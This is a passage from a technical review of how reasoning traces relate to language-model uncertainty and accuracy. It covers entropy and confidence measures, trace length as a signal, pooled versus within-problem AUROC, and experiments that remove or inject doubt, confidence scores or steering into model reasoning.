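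Baherwani and colleagues report a cleaner case of a format effect. They trained a model to answer two questions in one reply while penalising it for reasoning about the second question in the trace for the first. The first trace became empty talk. Removing it lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, and replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy to 96.5%. The drop therefore came from having nothing in that position, but a test of removal alone would have suggested that the empty talk contributed to the answer.

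Format effects are a smaller concern where filler helps. Opus 4.5 gained about equally from three different kinds of filler on the competition problems, so the filler was hardly confusing it, and the large lead of real reasoning over filler there most likely reflects content. Anthropic's training experiment also avoids the problem, because the model that learned to count to 3,000 had plenty of practice with that format and still did poorly. In mathematics, at least, extra computation accounts for a modest part of a trace's contribution, and most of the rest depends on its content.

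## Measuring uncertainty during reasoning

A model can reach the same answer through two traces but with much higher confidence after one of them. Developers would like to detect such differences while the model is still writing, so they can stop reasoning that has already succeeded or abandon an attempt that is likely to fail. Uncertainty may also help explain why traces vary in length. Long traces tend to end in less certain answers, perhaps because uncertainty leads the model to write more, because writing more increases uncertainty, or because hard questions cause both.

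### Four measures

Token entropy is how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. If pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, then

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

Token entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.5, and "but" and "wait" 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.5 bits; it would be zero if the model were certain to write "so". Researchers usually average the entropy over the whole trace. This takes only one trace, but it requires the model's probabilities, which commercial reasoning services do not provide, according to *SELFDOUBT*. Token entropy also includes uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may be undecided between "that leaves 91" and "so we have 91" while being certain of the 91.

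Answer entropy ignores wording. The experimenter has the model answer many times from the same point, either the question or a cut partway through the trace, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose that on the pencil problem, seven of ten answers are 13, two are 12 and one is 14:

$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

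Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, even if all ten are wrong.

Reasoning makes this kind of false agreement more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, with eight attempts at each problem, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the rate was 51% with reasoning on and 38% with it off, and it was higher with reasoning on for both models on all five question sets. The models made fewer errors when they reasoned, but the remaining errors were more likely to go unnoticed because answer entropy was low.

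Experimenters can measure a model's stated confidence by asking for it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. In another version, they asked for the score in a second message. Some models hardly vary their replies. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that only 3% to 13% of numerical ratings fell below the top of the scale. Experimenters can also ask a model whether a proposed answer is true or false and compare the probabilities of the two replies. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), this method gave DeepSeek's answers an average confidence of 0.78, although 91% of them were correct.

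Researchers can also estimate confidence from hidden states by training a probe on attempts they know to be right or wrong. Such probes depend heavily on their training data. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe on 256 responses from one question set at a time, using another 256 to choose its settings. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranked a random correct attempt above a random wrong one. Depending on the model, the average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81 on new responses from the same question set, and between 0.62 and 0.66 on other sets.

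AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, while calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches the success rate. Zeng and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on AIME problems was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.24 for a version trained on reasoning traces. But accuracy was also higher in the trained version, at 66% compared with 10%, so the gap would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.24 even if both models had always stated 90% confidence. The rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81 is better evidence that stated confidence became more informative.

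The four measures are not interchangeable, and even two versions of one measure can give different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies three estimators of confidence to the same traces and gets different values from each. Some differences are expected, because a model may be uncertain about many of the words in its reasoning yet reach the same answer every time.

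### Cause, effect or sign of difficulty

Doubt could lengthen a trace by leading the model to check its work or try another approach. The extra text could also change the uncertainty, by settling a calculation or by raising possibilities that the model had not considered. Or difficulty could be a confounder that affects both. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Several attempts at one question | Experimenter changes the length | Experimenter changes the uncertainty |
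|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty lengthens the trace | Less certain attempts run longer | Uncertainty stays the same | Length changes |
| A longer trace changes uncertainty | Certainty varies with length | Uncertainty changes | Length stays the same |
| Difficulty affects both | No relationship | Uncertainty stays the same | Length stays the same |

The explanations can also combine. A hard question may make the model uncertain, and the uncertainty may then make it write more.

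There is good evidence that the length of a model's solution partly reflects the problem's difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined difficulty as the share of other models that failed the problem. On two sets of competition mathematics, difficulty had rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 with solution length, and 0.51 on both sets with the model's answer entropy. The correlations with average token entropy were only 0.26 and 0.24. Among problems that the model itself had solved, the correlation with length was still 0.54 on average, so length indicates more than whether the model is about to fail.

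In *Verbal Confidence Saturation*, one model's stated confidence fell as its traces grew longer, with a correlation of −0.41. Adjusting for question difficulty weakened the correlation only to −0.36, so difficulty may not fully explain it. But no such adjustment is complete, because a question of average difficulty can be unusually hard for a particular model.

Uncertainty can also fall during each trace and still be higher at the end of long traces than at the end of short ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that average uncertainty falls as a trace progresses, whether or not the answer is right. Zeng and colleagues compared complete traces on science questions and found that longer ones ended with lower stated confidence. Both results would follow if harder questions led to longer traces and started with more uncertainty, and the extra reasoning removed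 only part of the difference. Someone who saw only the comparison between long and short traces might wrongly conclude that reasoning makes models less sure.

### Trace length as a sign of uncertainty

Counting tokens takes almost no computation and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether shorter traces were more often correct, using ten question sets and four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen2.5. On average, length predicted correctness almost as well as the model's stated confidence, with AUROCs within two or three points. The two signals overlapped only partly, and their sum, after both were put on a common scale, predicted correctness better than either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

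Trace length was a much weaker signal of accuracy before reasoning training. Althoubi summarises Devic and colleagues' AUROCs as 0.56–0.60 for the original models and 0.62–0.79 for the reasoning models. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy. They also tested two simpler explanations for the change.

Question difficulty could partly explain why trace length predicts correctness. When 10,000 mathematics questions were sorted by a difficulty rating from GPT-4o, length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. Sorting this way reduces the influence of difficulty but does not remove it, because questions with the same rating can differ greatly in how hard they are for the tested model.

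The other was a quirk of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an attempt by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. Training could therefore make wrong answers longer even if uncertainty had no effect. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.591, compared with 0.585 under ordinary GRPO. The increase evidently doesn't depend on the quirk, but it is small, and more than two-thirds of it comes from two of the ten question sets.

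In September 2026, Althoubi disputed the claim that reasoning training makes length a signal of uncertainty. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four models that reasoned and 0.878 for four that did not. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi attributed the difference between these results and those of Devic and colleagues to answer format. Across eight models, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

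Gemma's result shows that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training. But two of the four models in the comparison group were Qwen3 models that had been through reasoning training and had reasoning switched off for the test. Devic and colleagues tested models on the same questions before and after training, so answer format cannot explain why length became more informative in their study. Most likely, training can create the signal on some tasks, while on others it is already there. MATH-500 contains both easy and very hard problems, so length may predict success there largely because it tracks difficulty.

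Length also loses much of its value on new kinds of task. Compared with MATH-500, its AUROC on Althoubi's four other question sets was lower for all eight models, by 0.08 to 0.22. Two of those sets are multiple-choice, where lucky guesses limit every signal. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly. If it knew 18.1% of the answers and guessed the rest, only 47% of its correct answers came from knowledge. Even a perfect measure of what the model knew would then rank the lucky guesses no better than the wrong answers:

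$$0.47 \times 1 + 0.53 \times 0.5 \approx 0.735$$

Guessing cannot explain the whole decline in the length signal. It limits the other signals too, yet length had the largest or nearly the largest decline in every model.

Devic and colleagues found that counting words at which token entropy tends to be high, such as "maybe" and "wait", predicted correctness about as well as length did. Althoubi argues that such counts mostly reflect length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after he removed the part that length could predict. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives some evidence against this view. With the model, question and length held constant, wrong attempts at one task contained 0.44 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than correct ones. On another task, the estimated difference was in the same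 direction but too imprecise to rule out zero.

Adjusting for length can also remove too much. If uncertainty leads a model to write "maybe" and then try another approach, it causes both the hedging and the extra length. Removing the variation in hedging that length predicts would then discard most of the information about uncertainty, and hedging would wrongly appear uninformative.

### Lengthening a trace with the answer fixed

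The U-Space experiment of October 2026 varied trace length directly. Braun and colleagues gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty trace. They then filled the trace with a count, "1, 2, 3" and so on, at 100 lengths of up to about 20,000 tokens, and placed the same answer after it so that only the trace changed. At every length they checked that the model still gave this answer the highest probability.

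In the experiment, scores that summed over tokens rose steadily as the count grew longer, while scores that averaged over tokens fell towards the value for the count itself. For example, if the answer has five tokens with an entropy of 0.5 bits each, and each counting token adds 0.01 bits, then 1,000 tokens of counting raise total entropy from 2.5 to 12.5 bits but lower average entropy from 0.5 to about 0.012. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the same padding made the model both less and more certain. A score based on the first generated token hardly changed.

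Braun and colleagues' own measure uses only the hidden state at the end of the trace. They use words for doubt and certainty to find directions in the hidden states that correspond to four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity or missing information, and measure how strongly the final state points along them. This measurement changed modestly as the padding grew, then levelled off. Their complete score, U-Lens, multiplies it by average token entropy, which the padding does dilute.

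The experiment mainly tests the uncertainty scores, not the model. The model's actual uncertainty may have changed, since an answer can remain the most likely one while its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.60. It probably did not change much on such easy questions, because the researchers report that repeated sampling mostly produced a single answer. Counting also differs from ordinary reasoning, which can raise new doubts or settle old ones. The results therefore show that padding alone can change an uncertainty score, but not what another thousand tokens of real reasoning would do.

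In a separate analysis of natural traces, Braun and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. These are the averages over three models and four question sets:

| Measure | All responses | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Answer entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

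Token entropy and answer entropy evidently contain information that response length does not. But responses of similar length come from different questions, so this extra information could be about how difficult each question is.

### Why pooled scores mislead

A predictor can achieve a high AUROC without using anything the model wrote in its attempt. In the invented example from the discussion of confounding, the model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 30 of 100 hard ones. Consider a score that is high for every easy problem and low for every hard one. The 120 correct and 80 wrong attempts form 9,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. The score ranks the correct attempt higher in 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs and ties in 3,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81.

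Bulut derives the general relationship. AUROC compares random pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. Some pairs consist of two attempts at the same problem, and the rest come from different problems. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

With λ = 0.1, a within-problem AUROC of 0.5 and a between-problem AUROC of 0.9, the pooled AUROC is 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86. A predictor can therefore have a high pooled AUROC and still do no better than chance at picking which of two attempts at the same problem will succeed. Any score that depends only on the question has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives every attempt at that question the same value. This includes answer entropy when the experimenter samples the answers from the question alone rather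 than from a point inside the trace.

In practice, λ is often far smaller than 0.1. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems twice. Both attempts succeed on 25 problems, both fail on 25, and one succeeds and one fails on the other 50. Of the 10,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt, only 50 are from the same problem, so λ is 0.005. Even a predictor that always picked the better of two attempts at a problem would have a pooled AUROC only 0.0025 higher than one that picked at random. With one attempt per problem, as in each of Braun and colleagues' calculations, λ is zero and the result includes no within-problem comparisons.

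Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a model's attempt will succeed. He took 192,315 public attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems, and scored each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score recorded only whether that attempt had succeeded. The scores predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace. Studies that predict success from hidden states report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by a Llama model, the same kind of score reached 0.917. The pooled scores of the published predictors therefore cannot rule out that they relied on difficulty, though Bulut's results do not prove that they did.

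Bulut then rebuilt one of those predictors, a probe that used only the first four tokens of the trace. Joey David had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for it in 2025. Bulut used 128 MATH problems, with 256 attempts at each by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. His version reached 0.849 on a pooled sample of eight attempts per problem, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496 (confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). He calculated the second figure from all the attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, so the two figures come from different samples. However, those 22 problems contained 94% of all the failures, and the within-problem AUROC stayed near chance at each of ten points up to 512 tokens.

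The pooled score also soon fell, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. Bulut attributes this to information about the question that the first hidden states still carry, and that fades as the model writes. A probe of the hidden states would then be measuring the question's difficulty, and would do worse as the trace went on.

Bulut trained a probe specifically on differences between attempts at the same problem, and it detected some information about individual attempts, with an AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem worked well on only three of the 22. On two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning, so it would have been wrong to treat a short trace as a sign of confidence on those problems.

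If there is only one attempt per problem, researchers can instead check whether adding a signal improves a question-only control. Bulut did this for the two small models in his restart experiment. His control used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple features of its text and the model's identity, and had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding entropy and other signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. With only 33 test attempts, the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

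These results concern the early part of the trace and fairly small models. A signal near the end, where the model may already have written an answer, could be much more informative about whether a particular attempt is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty* predicts correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 from how uncertainty changes over a whole trace. Comparing attempts at the same problem would show how much of that predictive power comes from the attempt itself rather than from differences between problems.

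### Prediction and cause

Comparing attempts at the same problem can rule out difficulty as the only explanation, but false starts remain a possible one. A false start could make an attempt longer, less certain and less accurate, even if neither the length nor the uncertainty lowered its accuracy.

The order of events also does not show whether uncertainty caused a change in the reasoning. Suppose token entropy rises sharply, the model writes "wait", and a long recalculation follows. The uncertainty may have caused the recalculation, or an arithmetic mistake two lines earlier may have caused both. If the mistake caused both, the model might have recalculated even if its uncertainty had stayed low.

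The same signal can also indicate different things in different settings. Althoubi combined six signals into one predictor for each model. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer raised the predicted chance that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. Once a model has finished a trace, that probability may mostly reflect how strongly the trace points to one answer. Each signal's weight also depends on the other five signals, so these weights don't measure the effect of confidence alone.

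Even good predictors can do little to help choose between answers. Althoubi had models answer each question eight times and weighted the votes by various measures of confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set did significantly better than a simple majority vote. This result is expected if the signals mainly measure a question's difficulty, because giving every attempt at a question the same weight cannot change the winner. The test was also demanding, because the weighted and simple votes agreed 98.5% of the time.

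Measurement can identify attempts that are likely to fail and show whether a signal carries information beyond the difficulty of the question. But to learn whether a model would write less or answer differently if it expressed less doubt, an experimenter has to add or remove the doubt and let the model continue.

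## Changing the model's uncertainty

Experimenters can try to change a model's uncertainty by changing the words that express doubt, the confidence score the model states, or the hidden states from which a probe can predict an error. Changing one may not change the others. For example, a model may stop writing "maybe" but still vary its answers as much as before, and a confidence score of "10%" in its trace may not affect what it does next.

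A model's use of doubt words such as "wait" and "perhaps" follows its chance of success only loosely. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it solved at most half the time. Without a solution in the prompt, the model solved 30% and used an average of 182.5 doubt words per attempt. When the prompt contained a correct written solution without the reasoning behind it, the model solved 78% and used 159.8. When the prompt included the full reasoning, it solved 98% and used 8.8. The wording seems to have depended more on the reasoning available to imitate than on how likely the model was to be right.

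To show that uncertainty drives better reasoning, an experiment has to meet three conditions:

- The manipulation changes the model's uncertainty. Researchers should confirm this with a measure they did not alter themselves, such as answer entropy after they have inserted a doubtful sentence.
- The change leads to extra work, such as a check, a new approach or a request for help.
- The extra work helps more where the model is wrong than it hurts where the model is right.

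Overall accuracy can't show whether the third condition holds. Suppose doubt makes a model redo its work, and this corrects a quarter of its wrong answers but also makes a quarter of its right answers wrong. A model that starts with 20 right answers out of 100 gains 20 and loses 5, ending with 35. A model that starts with 80 gains 5 and loses 20, ending with 65. Doubt seems to help the first model and harm the second, although both models correct errors and introduce them at the same rate.

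### Blocking words of doubt

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, prevented two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models from writing nine words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check". Performance fell by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed the same doubt in other ways, writing "hold on" instead of "wait", or "it's possible that" instead of "maybe".

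Because of these substitutes, the experiment may understate how much doubt matters. It may also overstate it, because "check" and "alternatively" introduce actions as well as doubts, and banning any nine common words would push a model into phrasing it rarely uses. Banning nine equally frequent words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the drop comes from the unusual phrasing. The experiment doesn't establish the first condition, since nobody measured whether the models became more certain, and an overall score doesn't test the third.

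Kim and colleagues also tried to remove doubt through training, which leaves the models less room to express it in other ways. They told each model to proceed without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 of its correct traces, and trained it on them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The larger drop is less certain because the 32-billion-parameter model had scored 50%, 70% or 80% before this training, depending on the sampling settings, and the comparison uses the highest figure. The training traces also came only from problems that the model could solve without voicing doubt, which were probably easier than average.

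In their self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues penalised ten words that express doubt during reinforcement learning, even in attempts that ended correctly. The model wrote shorter traces and did worse at mathematics. This is better evidence that the penalty caused the decline, because the model was compared with one trained in an otherwise similar way. But the penalty changed length as well as wording, so the model may have done worse because it expressed less doubt or because it wrote out less of its working.

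The effect also depends on the task. Self-distillation trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that can see the solution, which makes its traces shorter and less hesitant. On a chemistry dataset with six main types of question, it raised scores faster than ordinary reinforcement learning did. On a broad set of mathematics problems, it lowered one model's performance on unseen contest problems by about 40%. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is largely redundant on familiar, repetitive tasks and more useful on new ones. This is plausible, but self-distillation changes much more than how often the model expresses doubt.

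Models can also learn to reason much better without these words. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that almost never used "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. "Hmm", "hold on" and similar phrases did not take its place. Some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format, since one starting model scored only 10.8% under the prompt used and 91.4% after training.

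Kou and colleagues attribute the use of "wait" mainly to training data that contained reasoning traces. This fits with the harm from blocking the word. A model trained on such data may usually begin a check with "wait", so blocking the word disrupts its checks. A model that never learned the habit can check its work in some other way.

### Adding doubt to a trace

If doubt helps, adding it to failed attempts should help correct them. Kim and colleagues took reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers from two Qwen3 base models, cut them after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length, and inserted a short phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." None of the phrases identified the error. Around 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. The advantage over continuing without a phrase was greatest at the 90% cut, where continuations without one almost never succeeded.

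At that point a model has usually almost finished, so any sentence that keeps it writing might give it another chance. The experiment didn't include a neutral sentence to test this. It also used only failed traces, so it couldn't show whether doubt harms correct ones. This matters because models often doubt sound work. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 judge doubts that four reasoning models had expressed without any visible error. On average, only 24.4% of these doubts came from attempts that were on a wrong path.

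d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, compared such unprompted changes of course with ones they requested. They collected over a million traces from models at various stages of reinforcement learning. About 6% contained a clear change of strategy after a phrase such as "wait". For their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%, but most of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. Within mathematics, and with the problem held constant, a change of strategy still went with a success rate about 8 points lower. False starts could explain this, as they could for long traces.

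To request a change, the researchers took the model's first answer and then prompted it again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They report how many answers changed in each direction, from which the last two columns below follow:

| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
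| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The 8.4-point gain for the smallest model, the paper's main positive result, closely resembles the invented example. The second pass made right answers wrong at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, and accuracy rose because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly meets the third condition, and Llama does the opposite.

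Chance alone doesn't explain the Qwen gains. Two equally good attempts at each problem would on average produce as many corrections as new errors, but Qwen2.5-1.5B made about 50,600 corrections and 23,500 new errors. However, the added text also told the model to think step by step, which is useful advice whether or not there is an error. The three alternative wordings the researchers tried also combined doubt with a request for careful or systematic work. Comparing these prompts with one that asks for careful work without suggesting an error would show what the doubt contributed.

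The researchers also compared cases by token entropy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gains were larger among the fifth of cases with the highest entropy. With the problem and the first outcome held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, depending on the wording. Among the larger models, entropy made no clear difference for Qwen2.5-7B, and higher entropy went with lower odds of success for Llama.

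Even the result for the small model comes from sorting cases by entropy, which doesn't change the model's uncertainty, so the first condition remains untested. Wrong answers given with high entropy may be easier to correct, in which case almost any second attempt would help more in those cases.

### Inserting a confidence score

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) changed the stated score directly. Four open models without reasoning training solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step they wrote two percentages, one for that step and one for whether the whole solution was on track. Theron used problems that a model solved in only some attempts, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first faulty step.

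Without intervention, the models' on-track scores gave no useful warning of errors. Average scores at the first error ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. The score fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Among steps at the same position, the score had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

Theron then cut each trace after the faulty step, set both scores to 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. In half of the runs, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps if the on-track score was below 50%. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer:

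| Model | 95% | 50% | 10% | 95%, with instruction | 50%, with instruction | 10%, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 37.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 16.1 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 3.5 | 24.0 | 38.5 |

A lower score led to more corrections in every model, even without the instruction. The inserted text differed only in the number, so disruption from the format can't explain this. With the instruction, in three of the models, a score of 10% worked almost as well as an outright statement that the step contained an error. The figures for Phi-4 are the least precise because they come from only 25 traces.

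The runs without the instruction are the better test of uncertainty, because the instruction makes the number partly a command, which a model could follow without becoming any less certain. The models didn't follow the instruction exactly, though. It applied only to scores below 50%, yet Qwen went back over its work about as often at 50% as at 10%.

The second condition is clearly met. Theron counted words such as "mistake" and "recalculate" in the continuations, and low scores made them much more common. But he also inserted scores after sound steps, and there the models reconsidered almost as readily. These are the results with the instruction:

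| Model | Reconsidered at 10%, faulty step | Reconsidered at 10%, sound step | Right answers after a sound step, 95% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 91.7% | 76.2% → 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 23.7% | 69.3% → 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% |

A low score therefore helps after a faulty step and hurts after a sound one. This looks like what the third condition requires, but a model that can't detect errors at all could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a model reaches the right answer in 10% of continuations after a faulty step and 90% after a sound one. Suppose also that a low score makes it start afresh in 40% of cases, and that half of its fresh attempts succeed. Its accuracy becomes

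$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 26\% \quad \text{after a faulty step}$$

$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 74\% \quad \text{after a sound step}$$

The low score raises accuracy by 16 points where the model was wrong and lowers it by 16 where it was right, without any checking. To test whether the model is merely starting over, an experimenter could delete the last few steps and let the model write them again. If a low score corrected more errors than such a restart, or spoiled fewer sound solutions, the model would be doing something more useful than starting over. Llama's results suggest that it did not start over completely. It reconsidered in over 90% of cases but succeeded more often after a sound step (53.4%) than after a faulty one (32.5%), so the earlier text probably still influenced it.

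For practical use, the question is how often an outside monitor must be right before its warnings do more good than harm. If "gain" is the accuracy won by a low score after a faulty step and "harm" is the accuracy lost after a sound one, the required share of correct warnings is

$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{gain} + \text{harm}}$$

For Llama with the instruction, this threshold is 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. The other models' thresholds with the instruction range from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral. If doubts were as unreliable as those Kim and colleagues found in reasoning models, where 24.4% were raised on a wrong path, they would do more good than harm in only one of Theron's eight combinations of model and prompt.

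These thresholds compare a score of 10% with a score of 95%, but the realistic alternative is to leave the model's own score in place. Without the instruction, Mistral's gain is 3.7 points over an inserted 95% but 1.8 points over its own score. Theron didn't test the models' own scores after sound steps, so the thresholds for that comparison are unknown.

### One sentence and the choice to seek help

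Extra work can also mean calling a tool, such as a web search. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied reasoning models that could either answer a question or call a tool. At the end of each trace, they inserted "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue. They tested nine open models on two sets of general-knowledge and reading questions.

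In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the models called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, and the range was 1.3 to 66.5. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. Restarting the model without adding a sentence changed almost nothing. A neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at", also had little effect in most cases. However, it cut tool use by 31.4 points for Qwen3-32B on one question set, so a model can evidently treat seemingly neutral wording as a sign that its answer is final.

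To check whether the models switched on the right questions, the researchers had each model answer without a tool. They called a change well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed, or switched to answering directly on one it had got right. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions unaided, and a doubtful sentence makes it switch to the tool on 20 of the 100. If it chose those 20 at random, about 14 would be questions it could have answered and 6 would be ones it needed help with, so 30% of the changes would be well targeted.

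The median share of well-targeted changes in the experiment was 42%, 2 points better than random selection. It was below half largely because 72% of the changes were towards using the tool, while the models could answer most of the questions without it. Some models were more selective. On the reading questions, 58% of Qwen3-4B's changes were well targeted, 19 points better than random, while Gemma4-E2B did 8 points worse than random.

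Comparison with random selection is uninformative when a model nearly always follows the inserted sentence. A model that always called the tool after a sentence expressing doubt and never after one expressing confidence would make every possible change, so it would match random selection exactly, however well it could detect its own errors. This may partly explain the low values for the two largest models, but the others do fail the third condition. Without any inserted sentence, the models called the tool slightly more often on questions they would fail, by a median of 5.6 points, but their responses to the sentence reflected little of that ability.

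Saxena and Upadhyay meet the second condition, since calling a tool is extra work, but they never ran the tools, so the effect on final answers is unknown. They also did not measure whether the sentence changed the model's uncertainty about its answer. The words "I do not feel confident" could trigger a tool call without changing the probability of the model's answer.

### Error signals in hidden states

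A model's hidden states can carry information about errors that its stated confidence lacks. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe on the hidden state at the end of a trace to predict whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones.

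They then tried four ways of using this signal to improve answers:

- Steering subtracted the direction associated with errors from the hidden states as the model wrote. At best, accuracy rose from 53% to 56% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 64% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The strongest setting lowered the smaller model to 47%.
- For selection, the model made up to 12 attempts and the probe chose among them. With 12 attempts, the probe's choices were right 62% of the time for the smaller model, compared with 56% for random choices and 75% for a majority vote.
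- Prompting the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
- Patching mixed hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt. An equal mixture reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it reveals the quality of the reasoning but can't be used to change it. The failure of selection points to a different problem, because a signal doesn't have to be causal to help choose among finished attempts. It only has to separate right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, and the pooled AUROC of 0.95 doesn't show that it does.

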